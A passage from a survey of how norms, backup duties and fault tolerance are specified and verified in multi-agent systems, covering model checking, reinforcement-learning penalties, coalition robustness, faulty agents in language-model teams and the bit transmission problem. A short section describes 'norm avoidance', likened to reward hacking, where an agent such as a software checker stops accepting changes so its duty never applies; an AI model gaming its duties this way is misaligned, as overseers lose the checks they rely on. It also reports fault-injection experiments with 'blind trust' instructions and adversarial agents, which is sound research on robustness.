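The ranks show which situations are worse but not by how much, so rank 6 is not necessarily twice as bad as rank 3. The order is also strict. At rank 5, nobody is watching the area and the drone has given away its position, yet this still ranks as better than rank 6, where the team has broken only one norm. That seems right if there is a single intruder. If a second vessel is on its way, I expect many commanders would prefer rank 6.

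### Testing whether a bad state is within reach

A model checker is a program that takes a model of a system's states and the possible moves between them, and determines whether a given formula is true of that model. Gasparini and colleagues encode the ranks in a model for the model checker PRISM. A norm's threshold is the best rank at which some world breaks it. The threshold is 2 for norms 1 and 5, 4 for norm 2, 6 for norm 3 and 11 for norm 4. The paper gives 10 for norm 4, but by its own definitions someone has sent a report in every world at rank 10. A norm's severity range is the set of all worlds that rank better than its threshold.

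A designer can now test whether the system can reach a bad state without leaving a given range. The researchers' example, with *s*₅ for "the world is within the range of norm 5", is:

E [*s*₅ U (¬(*i* ∨ *r*) ∧ *s*₅)]

E means that there is some possible sequence of moves, U means "until", and ∨ means "or". The formula is true if the team can reach a world where nobody has intercepted or reported the intruder, while staying within the range of norm 5 throughout. The designer hopes it is false.

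The paper does not give the checker's answer, but the table shows that it is no. The range of norm 5 contains only the two worlds at rank 1, and someone intercepts in both. The answer would still be no if the range included every world up to rank 10. The safety property therefore holds despite any violation of norms 1, 2 and 5, and despite a violation of norm 3 as long as someone sends the report.

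This result is close to true by definition, because norm 4 requires almost exactly what the safety property does. The checker is more useful when the outcome depends on the order of events. For example, the researchers suggest testing whether the team could intercept four vessels without ever leaving the area unmonitored. If designers also knew how likely each violation was, PRISM could calculate the probability of a bad outcome. In every case, the guarantee covers only a team that commits no violation as severe as the threshold, and the method does not keep the team below that threshold.

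### What the designer still has to settle

The designer must supply the severity order, and the results are only as good as that order. Gasparini and colleagues acknowledge that contrary-to-duty norms alone could produce any ranking. If *L*₁ describes the worlds that should have rank 1, *L*₂ those that should have rank 2, and so on, the designer can write:

- O*L*₁
- O(*L*₂/¬*L*₁)
- O(*L*₃/¬*L*₁ ∧ ¬*L*₂), and so on down to the last rank.

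They still prefer a severity order, because this chain requires the designer to know the whole ranking in advance and is a less natural way to write the norms. In the sea patrol, the chain would need 15 norms, whereas the severity order needs only four comparisons between the original five. A helicopter can also act on "monitor the area if the drone does not" more easily than on "bring about one of the worlds at rank 2".

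A more serious limitation is that two violations may be mild separately but grave together. Releasing untested software may be tolerable if the old version is still available, and deleting the old version may be tolerable if the new one has passed its tests. Doing both could leave users with broken software and no old version to restore. The researchers plan to let designers order sets of norms instead of single norms, but the number of sets grows quickly, from 32 for five norms to more than a million for 20.

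Norms 3 and 4 also don't specify an agent. If nobody sends the report, each agent can blame the other two. The model has only one variable for the report, so it would not record who sent it. Blame for a duty that no specific agent holds comes up again with the two factory robots.

The norms' failure to name which agent must intercept also matters before any interception fails. Suppose the drone breaks down. The helicopter must now monitor the area, so only the boat can intercept, but the norms still require only that "one of the three" do so. A designer could fix this with a longer chain of backup duties, in which the boat must intercept, the helicopter must do so if the boat cannot, and the drone must do so if neither can. Each duty would have to depend on what the other agents are already doing.

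### Penalties as a measure of severity

Gasparini and colleagues use an example from criminal law to argue against giving each violation a number of penalty points. If a robbery typically leads to six months in prison and a murder to 25 years, it does not follow that 50 robberies are as bad as one murder.

Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, use penalty points to help a planning program choose the least bad plan when it cannot reach its goal lawfully. An earlier version of the planner took the shortest plan in such cases, even if the car failed to stop for pedestrians. With penalties, it avoids actions that could harm people. But the paper's illustrative scale runs only from 1 to 3 points. Rolling past a stop sign carries a penalty of 2 points and failing to stop for pedestrians carries 3, so a plan with two missed stop signs would rank as worse than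 one that endangers pedestrians. The paper later refines the penalty for the pedestrian rule. A severity order would avoid the problem from the start, because no number of missed stop signs could outweigh the danger to pedestrians.

### Why learning agents need graded penalties

Numbers are harder to avoid in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards and punishments. Training produces a policy, which determines the agent's action in each situation.

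Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used a theorem prover to decide when to punish the agent. The agent received a fixed penalty if the prover could show that the norms forbade its action, and none otherwise. This worked poorly for backup duties. Suppose an agent can intercept, report or do nothing, but only one at a time. It ought to intercept, and if it does not, it ought to report. The duty to intercept then implies that reporting and doing nothing are both forbidden. In Neufeld's system this implication overrode the backup duty, so the agent received the same penalty for reporting as for doing nothing.

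A larger penalty would not have helped, since it would have applied equally to both actions. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) identifies the same flaw in standard deontic logic, which sorts worlds only into ideal and non-ideal ones. Neufeld pointed out the problem in the 2022 paper and suggested grading the penalties.

### Counting violations and pricing them separately

The simplest way to grade penalties is to count violations, as Neufeld (2024) proposed in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*. Reporting then incurs one violation and doing nothing incurs two, so the agent has a reason to report. But a plain count treats all violations as equally severe, so in the sea patrol it would again rank the world where the intruder is reported but escapes above the one where the drone leaves its post to intercept.

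Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, give each norm its own penalty. They test this on a simulated merchant that collects wood and ore and carries them to market. Bandits attack it in dangerous areas, where it can fight, try to escape or hand over its goods. Without norms, the merchant learns to take the most profitable route and fight. The researchers add two norms:

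- The merchant must not enter a dangerous area (penalty 5).
- If bandits attack it in a dangerous area, it must hand over its goods (penalty 120).

The merchant has to cross one dangerous area on the map. There it hands over its goods, as the backup duty requires. It then avoids a second dangerous area, even though the route through it offers more to collect. It has therefore learned to follow the backup duty after an unavoidable violation and to avoid committing another.

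This result requires a separate penalty for each norm. If a designer combines both norms into a single requirement, the backup duty adds nothing, because a merchant that never enters a dangerous area never has to hand over its goods there. Once the merchant has entered, it has already broken the combined requirement and faces no further penalty for keeping its goods. For a similar reason, the system resets after each violation. Without the reset, the merchant would have gone through the second dangerous area as well, since the punishment would have been the same either way.

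The researchers also found that punishing violations works better than rewarding compliance. An agent complies with a conditional duty whenever the condition is false, so it can collect rewards by wasting time. In one small example, no reward could work, because it had to be above 103 for the merchant to obey the norm but below 60 for it to finish its journey instead of lingering in a dangerous area.

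### Computing the penalties from a ranking

The penalties of 5 and 120 came from trial and error. In a follow-up paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), the designer ranks the norms and an algorithm computes the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. For the merchant's two norms, these are 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for failing to hand over the goods, and the merchant behaves as before.

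These numbers do not measure severity. The penalty for breaking the backup duty is over 20 times as large, probably because the merchant loses so much by handing over the goods that only a heavy penalty makes it worthwhile. In another of their examples, reaching the market before sunset takes priority over avoiding danger, yet the computed penalties are 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. This supports Gasparini and colleagues' warning against inferring severity from a list of penalties. A designer who wants to know how bad a violation is should look at the ranking and treat the penalty as the amount needed to make the agent respect that ranking.

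A proof shows that the method's policy minimises violations in the designer's order of priority. But the method requires a lot of computation. The example with the market and the sunset has only two norms, yet it took about two and a half hours on a machine with up to 256 GB of memory.

### Results in a larger environment

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) replaces the exact computation with a search. The search trains agents with each of 100 combinations of penalties and keeps the combination that scores best. The agents are neural networks that play Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts that chase it. The hardest version has three norms. Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, must eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, and must give up a turn if it eats one. The first two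 conflict, so some violation is inevitable, and the third is a backup duty.

The researchers used two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO. The averages per game were:

| | DQN, no norms | DQN, three norms | PPO, no norms | PPO, three norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosts eaten | 3.71 | 0.86 | 3.64 | 1.10 |
| Failures to give up a turn | 3.43 | 0.0 | 3.39 | 0.0032 |
| Failures to eat a ghost in time | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
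| Games won | 84% | 77% | 85% | 90% |
| Score | 1,490 | 856 | 1,498 | 1,030 |

Norms improved compliance with the backup duty by more than eating fewer ghosts can explain. Without norms, the agents failed to give up a turn after more than 90 percent of the ghosts they ate. With norms, the PPO agents failed after about 0.3 percent and the DQN agents never failed. This is good evidence that a learning agent can learn a backup duty even when its other norms conflict. But giving up one turn is a small sacrifice in this game, so it is an easier test than the merchant's duty to hand over everything it carries.

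The 2026 paper also gives a reason not to apply a severity order too strictly. Suppose a self-driving car's most important norm is to avoid collisions. Any trip carries some risk of a collision, so a car that followed the order strictly would never drive. The researchers instead give each norm a weight that grows with its priority, by a factor of 10 per level in their main experiments. A large improvement on a minor norm can then outweigh a tiny loss on a major one.

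In the sea patrol, the three levels of severity would have weights of 10, 100 and 1,000. Revealing the drone's position would be worthwhile only if it cut the probability of a missed interception by more than one percentage point. Under a strict order, any reduction would justify revealing it. The weights reintroduce the kind of trade-off that Gasparini and colleagues wanted to avoid, but an agent that acts under uncertainty probably needs one.

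The results above come from agents that received a description of the game's features, such as the positions of the ghosts. Agents trained on images of the game did not learn good policies for the version with the backup duty, mainly because the punishment for not eating a ghost came too late for them to connect it with its cause. The method also assumes that the system can reliably detect violations. If it can't, it will punish the wrong actions or miss violations.

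Agents may also find ways to stop a norm from applying. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, where an agent earns its reward in a way the designer did not intend. Conditional duties seem particularly exposed to it. For example, a software checker that must test every change it receives could stop accepting changes.

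Designers can look for some of these problems before they deploy an agent. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) write duties as logical formulas with probabilities, such as a delivery drone's duty to avoid a playground in at least 75 percent of its possible flights. One algorithm checks whether the agent's best policy guarantees this, and another adjusts the policy if it does not. A designer could check a backup duty the same way by starting from a state in which the agent has already broken the primary duty.

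In both the merchant and the Pac-Man experiments, the agent that breaks the primary duty also has the backup duty. The sea patrol's second norm instead requires the helicopter to act when the drone fails. To learn this, the helicopter would need training in which the drone sometimes leaves its post, and some way to find out when it does.

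## A shared computer room: whose compliance the system needs

The severity ranking in the sea patrol shows how bad each violation is, but not which agents the team can least afford to have fail. Ågotnes and colleagues study that question with the example of a computer room at a conference. It has one printer, two scanners and three PCs, which four agents share:

| Agent | What it needs at the same time |
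|---|---|
| *a* | the printer and a PC |
| *b* | the printer and a scanner |
| *c* | a scanner and a PC |
| *d* | a scanner |

The agents take turns picking things up or putting them back. The objective is that, at any moment, every agent will at some later point hold the full set of things it needs. The norm that should achieve this requires an agent that holds its full set to release all of it on its next turn.

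### Deleting the forbidden moves

The model is a graph. Each state records who holds what and whose turn it is, and each arrow between states is a move by one agent. A norm is a set of forbidden arrows. It must allow at least one arrow from every state, so that there is always a lawful move.

If everyone complies, nobody uses a forbidden arrow, so the designer can delete them all and check whether the objective holds in the remaining graph. If only some agents comply, the designer deletes only those agents' forbidden arrows. Violators keep all their moves, and the objective has to hold on every remaining path, whether or not they use the forbidden ones.

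Even agents that violate their obligations follow some rules. No agent takes something it does not need, holds two things of the same kind or picks up two new things in one turn, and an agent always takes something useful if it can. Ågotnes and colleagues delete the moves that break these rules before the analysis starts. They also seem to assume that an agent keeps what it has collected until it has the full set. Otherwise *a* could go on swapping a PC for the printer and never hold both.

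### Sufficient and necessary coalitions

A coalition is any subset of the agents. Two properties of a coalition matter here:

- It is sufficient if the objective holds whenever all its members comply, whether or not anyone else does.
- It is necessary if the objective holds only when all its members comply.

If *a* violates the norm, it can take the printer and keep it forever, and then *b* never gets its full set. If *b* violates the norm, it can block *a* in the same way. The coalition {*a*, *b*} is therefore necessary.

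The coalition {*a*, *b*} is not sufficient, because *c* and *d* could each keep a scanner and leave none for *b*. If *c* complies as well, *d* can keep only one scanner, and *b* and *c* take turns with the other. The same is true if *d* complies instead of *c*. The only sufficient coalitions are therefore {*a*, *b*, *c*}, {*a*, *b*, *d*}, and the full set of four.

Every sufficient coalition contains every necessary one. So if two coalitions with no member in common are each sufficient, no agent is indispensable. Designers can use this to rule out a single point of failure without testing each agent separately.

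The result depends on what violators can do. If they could also take things they do not need, *c* or *d* could take the printer, and the compliance of all four agents would be necessary. A lock that opens the printer only for *a* and *b* would remove that danger. Such a lock is a form of regimentation, and here it reduces the number of agents that have to be trustworthy.

### Counting violators

A designer may not know which agents will fail but may have an idea of how many. A norm is *k*-sufficient if the objective holds whenever any *k* agents comply, and *k*-necessary if the objective holds only when at least *k* agents comply. A norm is *k*-robust if it is both, so that the objective holds exactly when at least *k* agents comply. A norm's resilience is the largest number of agents that can violate it, no matter which ones, without the objective failing.

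The resilience of the computer room is 0, because either *a* or *b* alone can defeat the objective. The norm is not *k*-robust for any *k*. At least three agents must comply, but not every group of three is enough.

Ågotnes and colleagues then change the example twice:

| Situation | Smallest sufficient coalitions | Agents whose compliance is necessary | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agents, original needs | {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*a*, *b*, *d*} | *a* and *b* | 0 |
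| Agent *a* has left | any two of *b*, *c* and *d* | none | 1 |
| All four agents, each needs only a PC | any two | none | 2 |

When *a* leaves, nobody competes with *b* for the printer. The three remaining agents all need one of the two scanners. If one violator keeps a scanner, the others can share the second, but two violators can keep both. When all four agents need only a PC, two violators can keep two of the three PCs and the other agents can share the third, but three violators can keep them all. The norm is 2-robust in both variants.

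Resilience describes the worst case, so it is 0 in the original room even though the system would survive the failure of *c* or the failure of *d*. A remedy is hard to identify from this number alone, but easier to identify from the necessary coalition, because its members, *a* and *b*, are the two agents that need the printer. A second printer would raise the resilience to 1, but no higher, because two violators could still keep both scanners.

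### When more compliance defeats the objective

Extra compliance never hurts an objective that must hold on every path, such as "no untested change ever reaches users". Compliance only deletes arrows, and a statement about all paths stays true when some paths disappear.

An objective of the form "it is possible that" can hold when some agents comply and fail when more do. Ågotnes and colleagues use the objective that *b* might never get its full set, and set aside why anyone would want that. This objective holds if only *b* complies, because *a* might keep the printer, but it fails if *a*, *b* and *c* all comply.

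A designer could well have a more sensible objective of this kind. Suppose three agents each store a copy of an old software version, and a norm requires each to delete its copy to save space. The objective "it is possible to restore the old version" still holds if one or two agents comply, but not if all three do.

A designer can check whether a coalition is sufficient for an "always" objective with one run of a model checker, because the worst case is that nobody else complies. For a "possible" objective, the designer may also have to test every larger coalition that contains the original one. In a team of 20 agents, 32,768 coalitions contain a given group of five.

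Ågotnes and colleagues prove that checking sufficiency is co-NP-complete in general. This means anyone can quickly confirm a counterexample once they have it, but no known method is guaranteed to find one quickly. The same result applies to necessity, *k*-sufficiency, *k*-necessity and *k*-robustness. Designing a norm is harder still. If the designer trusts only certain agents and asks whether any norm would work with their compliance alone, the search covers all possible norms, and even checking one can be hard. An "always" objective makes the sufficiency check easy relative to the size of the graph, but the graph can be huge.

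### A formula for who has to work

Engineers often describe robustness in a way that neither a single coalition nor a number can express. Ågotnes and colleagues' example is a system that will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works, and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works too. They write this as a condition on the coalition of working parts:

nei(*S*) ∧ (nei(*R*) ∨ incl(*a*))

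Here *S* is the set of sensors, *R* is the set of relief valves, and *a* is the shutdown. The expression nei(*S*) means that the coalition includes at least one member of *S*, and incl(*a*) means that it includes *a*.

With two sensors and two valves, there are 32 combinations of working and broken parts, and the formula is true of 21 of them. The resilience is only 1, because two broken sensors are enough to cause overheating. That figure doesn't show that the system survives some combinations of three failures, such as one sensor, one valve and the shutdown.

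For the computer room, the formula is incl(*a*) ∧ incl(*b*) ∧ nei({*c*, *d*}). A formula of this kind can express any robustness condition, if necessary by listing every coalition whose compliance is enough, but the list may grow exponentially with the number of agents.

### Counting violations instead

French, McCabe-Dansted and Reynolds published a temporal logic of robustness in 2007 that counts forbidden steps. As Ågotnes and colleagues describe it, a statement is robustly true of a path if it is true of that path and of every path that branches off from it, takes at most one forbidden step and then complies. The logic does not represent agents, so only the system as a whole can comply or deviate.

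Counting violations and counting violators can lead to opposite conclusions. If *a* keeps the printer for one extra round and then complies, *b* only waits longer. The computer room therefore tolerates one violation but not one violator, because a violator may break the norm on every turn.

Counting violations suits accidents such as a lost message, after which the agent behaves normally again, while counting violators suits cases where an attacker controls an agent. For some safety properties the distinction hardly matters, because even one violation, such as a release of untested code, is unacceptable.

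### What the compliant agents can still do

The coalitions show whether the objective survives a violation, the third of the four questions. The graph also contains the states that follow the violation, and each forbidden move belongs to an agent, so the violator is easy to identify. But the analysis gives the compliant agents no new duties.

This can make things worse in the computer room. Suppose *a* keeps the printer. Agent *b* picks up a scanner and waits. It never has its full set, so the norm never requires it to put the scanner back. If *c* then keeps the other scanner, *d* gets nothing, although *b* is holding a scanner it cannot use. A backup duty to put things back after, say, ten rounds of waiting would help *d*, though not *b*.

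*Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems* (Knobbout and Dastani, 2012) presents a logic that can express whether an agent has a lawful strategy that guarantees a result, under a stated assumption about how far the other agents comply.

In one example, two trains wait at opposite ends of a tunnel with room for one. They choose at the same moment whether to go or wait, and they crash if both go. One norm forbids the pair to enter together. Another forbids train 2 to wait while train 1 has not yet gone through. If train 1 can assume that train 2 obeys, it can guarantee safe passage for both by waiting. Train 2 can't guarantee safe passage, even if it obeys its own norm, because train 1 might go as well. The ban on entering together applies to the pair, and no norm requires train 1 by itself to wait.

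A separate duty on train 1 to wait would close this gap. The logic would help a designer notice that the duty is missing, but it describes what an agent can guarantee, not what the agent ought to do.

### Faulty agents in teams of language models

Nobody can draw the full graph of states for a team of language models, so researchers insert faults and measure the damage. *PublicAgent* (2025), which describes a team that analyses open data, reports a test in which the researchers removed agents to see which were necessary. Without the discovery agent or the analysis agent, the team produced no meaningful output. Without the intent agent or the report agent, it still produced an answer, but with less detail or with gaps in the logic. Discovery and analysis are thus necessary for any answer, and a good answer needs all four agents.

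A faulty agent can do more harm than a missing one because others may rely on its work. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six existing team designs. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages. The teams wrote code, solved maths problems, translated and judged texts. The average loss, on scales from 0 to 100, was 5.5 points for hierarchical teams, 10.5 for flat teams and 23.7 for linear ones. (The paper's conclusion gives higher losses for the hierarchical teams, 12.1 and 9.2 percent for the two methods.)

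A later experiment seems to contradict this ranking. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted, delayed, corrupted or cut parts out of messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. Flat teams succeeded in 53.0 percent of the runs with faults, compared with 3.3 percent for sequential teams and 3.2 percent for hierarchical ones.

The labels explain much of the disagreement:

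| Structure | Huang and colleagues: design and average loss | Zhou and colleagues: design and success with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or sequential | one-way chain; 23.7 points | one-way chain; 3.3% |
| Flat | agents reply to each other; 10.5 points | chain plus a direct path from the worker to the final decision; 53.0% |
| Hierarchical | higher-level agent sees several answers to the same task; 5.5 points | one supervisor and one worker; 3.2% |

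In both experiments, the best structure is the one whose final decision does not depend on a single source or path, and this property matters more than the structure's name. This fits the theory, in which no agent is indispensable if separate groups of agents are each sufficient.

Zhou and colleagues' detailed results support this reading. When the worker's evidence got lost on its way to the next agent, the flat team's success rate was about 66 points higher than that of the other teams, because the evidence also travelled by the direct path. When the fault occurred before the worker had produced the evidence, the difference was less than one point. In a separate test where the fault affected every path that carried the evidence, the flat team failed in all 18 runs.

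Switching to a flat structure also fixed 19 to 27 percent of failed runs, while switching the language model fixed at most 4.5 percent. That comparison covers only three fairly small or inexpensive models, so I would not assume it holds for the strongest ones. Agents using those might notice a gap and ask for the missing evidence.

Structure also seems to affect how a system fails. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 851 recorded runs. Pipelines tended to lose information between stages, teams with a central hub tended to fail at verification, and teams with a shared message pool more often drifted from the specification. Differences between the software frameworks behind the runs could partly explain these patterns, but similar patterns appeared in a set of runs that all used one framework.

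### Instructions to trust, and instructions to check

A duty to rely on a colleague can be a weakness in itself. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 15 types of fault in three team designs. One fault, "blind trust", is an added instruction to accept whatever another agent says. It resembles the original rule for the software deployer, which had to release every change it received from the checker. With this instruction, a linear coding team solved none of the tasks it had solved before.

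A team with a critic that sends work back for correction did better, but only with the weaker model, DeepSeek-V3, where it kept 71 percent of its successes, compared with 6 percent with GPT-5. The researchers think this is because GPT-5 followed the bad instruction more strictly. An agent that reliably complies is therefore only as safe as its norms. The comparison between designs is less certain, because each design worked on a different type of task.

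Huang and colleagues tried the opposite instruction, telling every agent to challenge the messages it received. They also added an inspector that reviewed and corrected all messages. A linear coding team scored 76.2 without faults and 43.3 with a faulty coder. The score rose to 70.7 with the duty to challenge alone, 74.4 with the inspector alone, and 75.0 with both, which recovers 96 percent of the loss. This is good evidence that duties for the compliant agents can make up for a weak structure, although the models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old.

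*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) combines a duty to check with a condition on the network's structure. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, discards up to *F* of those that score below its own, and revises its answer in light of the rest. The method assumes that no reliable agent has more than *F* faulty neighbours. The network must also be (*F*+1)-robust, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with *F*+1 or more neighbours outside that group. Every agent then still has a neighbour's answer to use after discarding *F* answers, and information can still spread from at least one agent to all the others.

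The researchers tested teams of seven with four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that always claimed to be certain. On commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, average accuracy stayed at 69.5 percent. With an earlier method that relied on the confidence each agent reported, it fell from 69.0 to 14.3 percent. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) had found language-model agents more reliable than traditional ones across various networks, but this result shows how much their reliability depends on the way they weigh each other's messages. The theoretical guarantee is only that the answers an agent keeps score at least as well as the worst answer from a reliable agent, so it depends on how well the agent can score answers.

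### Violations that leave no trace in the result

A team's success rate does not measure how often its members broke their norms. *OrchestraBench* (2026) criticises common benchmarks for reporting only whether the task succeeded and not how far an error spread.

In *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, Han (2026) deliberately broke the rule for admitting evidence in 72 runs, and the team still gave the correct answer in 43. In one run, two reports were copies of the same news story. The rule required the team to count them once, but the admission step counted them twice. The agent that combined the evidence had the same rule in its instructions, so it merged the copies and reached the right answer. This duplication protected the result, but it also hid the violation from anyone who looked only at the answer.

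Some violations go unnoticed even when the task fails. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, a lost handoff of evidence always produced a visible error, but when a message arrived with part of its content missing, 76 percent of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign of a problem. In those runs, an agent with a duty to respond to a colleague's failure could not have done so, because it had accepted the incomplete message as normal.

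## Sending one bit: what an agent can know when its partner may be faulty

An agent can respond to a colleague's failure only if it can find out about it. The bit transmission problem, a standard example in distributed computing, shows how much an agent can learn from messages alone. A sender has one bit, a 0 or a 1, and must get it to a receiver. The channel may lose any message in either direction, but it never alters one. The agents follow this protocol:

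1. The sender sends the bit again and again until it receives an acknowledgement, and then stops.
2. The receiver does nothing until it receives the bit. From then on, it keeps sending acknowledgements.

Governatori, Lomuscio and Sergot point out in *A tableux system for Deontic Interpreted Systems* that the receiver can never know whether its acknowledgement has arrived, because the sender does not answer it. They also assume that the channel is fair, meaning that a message eventually gets through if an agent keeps repeating it.

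### What an acknowledgement tells the sender

An agent's local state is all the information it has. If the bit is 0 and both agents follow the protocol, the system can be in one of three states:

| State | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | has no acknowledgement | has nothing |
| 2 | has no acknowledgement | has the bit |
| 3 | has an acknowledgement | has the bit |

In this theory, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every possible state of the system in which the agent's local state is the same as it is now. If the sender has an acknowledgement, the system can only be in state 3, so the sender knows that the receiver has the bit. A sender without an acknowledgement cannot tell state 1 from state 2, and a receiver with the bit cannot tell state 2 from state 3.

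Governatori and colleagues derive the sender's knowledge from four assumptions:

- If the sender has an acknowledgement, it knows that it has one.
- The sender knows the value of the bit.
- If the receiver has received the bit, it knows the value.
- If the sender has an acknowledgement, the receiver has received the bit.

Suppose the sender has an acknowledgement and the bit is 0. The sender knows both facts, so they hold in every state it cannot rule out. By the last assumption, the receiver has received the bit in all those states, so it knows the bit is 0. The sender therefore knows that the receiver knows the bit. The last assumption fails if the receiver sends acknowledgements it should not send.

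### Correct and incorrect states

Lomuscio and Sergot, in *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, extend this model to agents that may break the protocol. They divide each agent's local states into green ones, which its specification allows, and red ones, which it does not. A crash can put an agent in a red state just as a lie can, so red marks a violation but not necessarily a fault. With S for the sender and R for the receiver, the model has three operators:

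- K_S *p*: the sender knows *p*, in the sense above.
- O_R *p*: *p* is true in every state of the system where the receiver is in a green local state.
- K_S^R *p*: *p* is true in every state that the sender cannot rule out and where the receiver is in a green local state. In other words, the sender knows *p* on the assumption that the receiver is working correctly.

The assumption can also be about a group of agents. The designer then has to decide whether the group counts as working correctly only when all its members do, or when at least one does.

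Lomuscio and Sergot warn that, despite the letter O, O_R *p* does not mean that the receiver ought to bring about *p*. Like standard deontic logic, the operator gives no guidance to an agent already in a red state. The designer has to specify in the protocol what the agent does in each red state.

Conditional knowledge, K_S^R *p*, is weaker than knowledge because *p* may be false if the receiver is faulty. But whether the sender has this conditional knowledge depends only on its own local state, so the sender always knows whether it has it and can act on it.

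The operator becomes useless once the sender can tell that the receiver is faulty, and the sender then needs a different rule. The receiver is faulty in every state the sender considers possible, so every statement counts as known on the assumption that the receiver is correct, including both "the receiver has the bit" and "the receiver does not have the bit".

### Missing acknowledgements, false ones and a controller

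In *Automatic verification of deontic interpreted systems by model checking via OBDD's*, Raimondi and Lomuscio model a receiver that may get the bit and fail to acknowledge it. The receiver is in a red (faulty) state if it has the bit but has at some point failed to send an acknowledgement. If the sender gets an acknowledgement, the receiver must have the bit, whether its state is green or red, so the sender knows the bit arrived without having to assume that the receiver is working correctly.

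The drawback of the omission is that the sender may go on sending forever. Fairness does not prevent this, since it covers only messages that an agent sends. But if the safety property is that the sender never stops too early, it still holds.

Lomuscio and Sergot suggest a simple recovery procedure in which the receiver returns to a green state by sending the overdue acknowledgement. In Raimondi and Lomuscio's model, the red state instead records that the receiver once failed. A designer who wants to assign blame later should keep such a record somewhere, even if the receiver has since sent the acknowledgement.

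A receiver that sends acknowledgements before it has received anything causes a worse problem. If one of these reaches the sender before the bit reaches the receiver, the sender stops sending and the receiver may never get the bit. The sender can therefore no longer conclude from an acknowledgement that the receiver has the bit. The formula O_R(*a* → *b*) is still true, where *a* means that the sender has an acknowledgement and *b* that the receiver has received the bit. The earlier proof still works if it covers only states with a correct receiver, so the sender has conditional knowledge that the receiver knows the bit.

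Raimondi and Lomuscio confirmed both results with a model checker, which took about 0.05 seconds per formula. The sender's plain knowledge held despite omissions but not false acknowledgements, while its conditional knowledge held despite both. This conditional knowledge does not protect the receiver, because the sender stops whether the acknowledgement is true or false. But it lets the designer see exactly whose correct behaviour the guarantee depends on.

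*The bit transmission problem revisited* (Lomuscio and Sergot, 2002) shows how to specify error recovery, using the example of an agent that does something it should not do. If the receiver sends a false acknowledgement, recovery has to restart the sender. The receiver could send a retraction repeatedly until the bit arrives, and the sender could resume whenever it gets a retraction. The receiver can do this because it observes both its own mistake and the arrival of the bit. But the procedure relies on the agent that caused the problem, so it suits a temporary malfunction better than an attack.

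Their third variant allows both kinds of fault and adds a controller, C, that enforces the protocol. The controller watches the channel and blocks false acknowledgements, but it cannot see the receiver's internal state. The sender then knows that the receiver knows the bit, on the assumption that the controller works correctly.

| Possible fault | What the receiver has when the sender has an acknowledgement | Does the sender know that the receiver has the bit? |
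|---|---|---|
| none | the bit | yes |
| missing acknowledgements | the bit | yes |
| false acknowledgements | the bit or nothing | only if it assumes a correct receiver |
| both, with a controller | the bit, if the controller works | only if it assumes a correct controller |

The controller probably does more than move the problem from one agent to another. If a faulty controller can let false acknowledgements through but cannot invent any, the sender is wrong only when both the receiver and the controller fail, so neither agent's correct behaviour is indispensable. A faulty controller can still block genuine acknowledgements, which makes the sender keep sending for longer than necessary.

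### Duties need a trigger that their bearer can observe

In these models, a protocol assigns a set of permitted actions to each local state, so it cannot require an agent to act differently in two situations that leave it in the same local state. For example, the sender cannot follow the backup duty "if the receiver's acknowledgement was false, send the bit again", because a false acknowledgement puts it in the same local state as a true one. Similarly, the deployer in the software team cannot follow the rule "if the checker skipped the test, hold the change" if it receives the same message whether or not the checker ran the test.

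A duty that applies because of another agent's violation therefore needs a trigger that the agent with the duty can observe. The original protocol already has one, since the sender must repeat the bit until it receives an acknowledgement, and it can check whether it has received one. A missing acknowledgement may mean that the channel lost the bit, the channel lost the acknowledgement, or the receiver never sent one. The sender does not need to know which, because repeating the bit helps in the first case and does little harm in the other two.

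Repeating the message is not enough if the receiver has crashed. A designer could add the rule "if there is no acknowledgement after 100 rounds, call a person". The sender can observe this trigger too, but it is only a sign of a violation. A fair channel eventually delivers a repeated message, but there is no limit on how long this takes, so the sender will sometimes call a person when the receiver has done nothing wrong. Waiting for more rounds means fewer false alarms but a slower response to real failures. The EU AI Act accepts a similar risk of error when it requires an authority to investigate once the authority has "sufficient reason" to think a notified body is failing.

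Another option is to change the protocol so that violations are more detectable. If every acknowledgement had to repeat the value of the bit, a receiver that had not got the bit would have to guess, and the sender would catch half of the wrong acknowledgements if the guesses were random. Longer messages would make a lucky guess much less likely. Similarly, the deployer could ask the checker for the test's output on an input the deployer chose.

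Designers may find it natural to write duties based on what an agent knows or believes, such as "send the bit unless you believe the receiver has it". *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* analyses the bit transmission problem with programs of this kind. Such a program counts as a solution only if the receiver eventually learns the bit under every ordinary protocol that implements the program. The designer therefore still needs a protocol whose conditions the agent can check.

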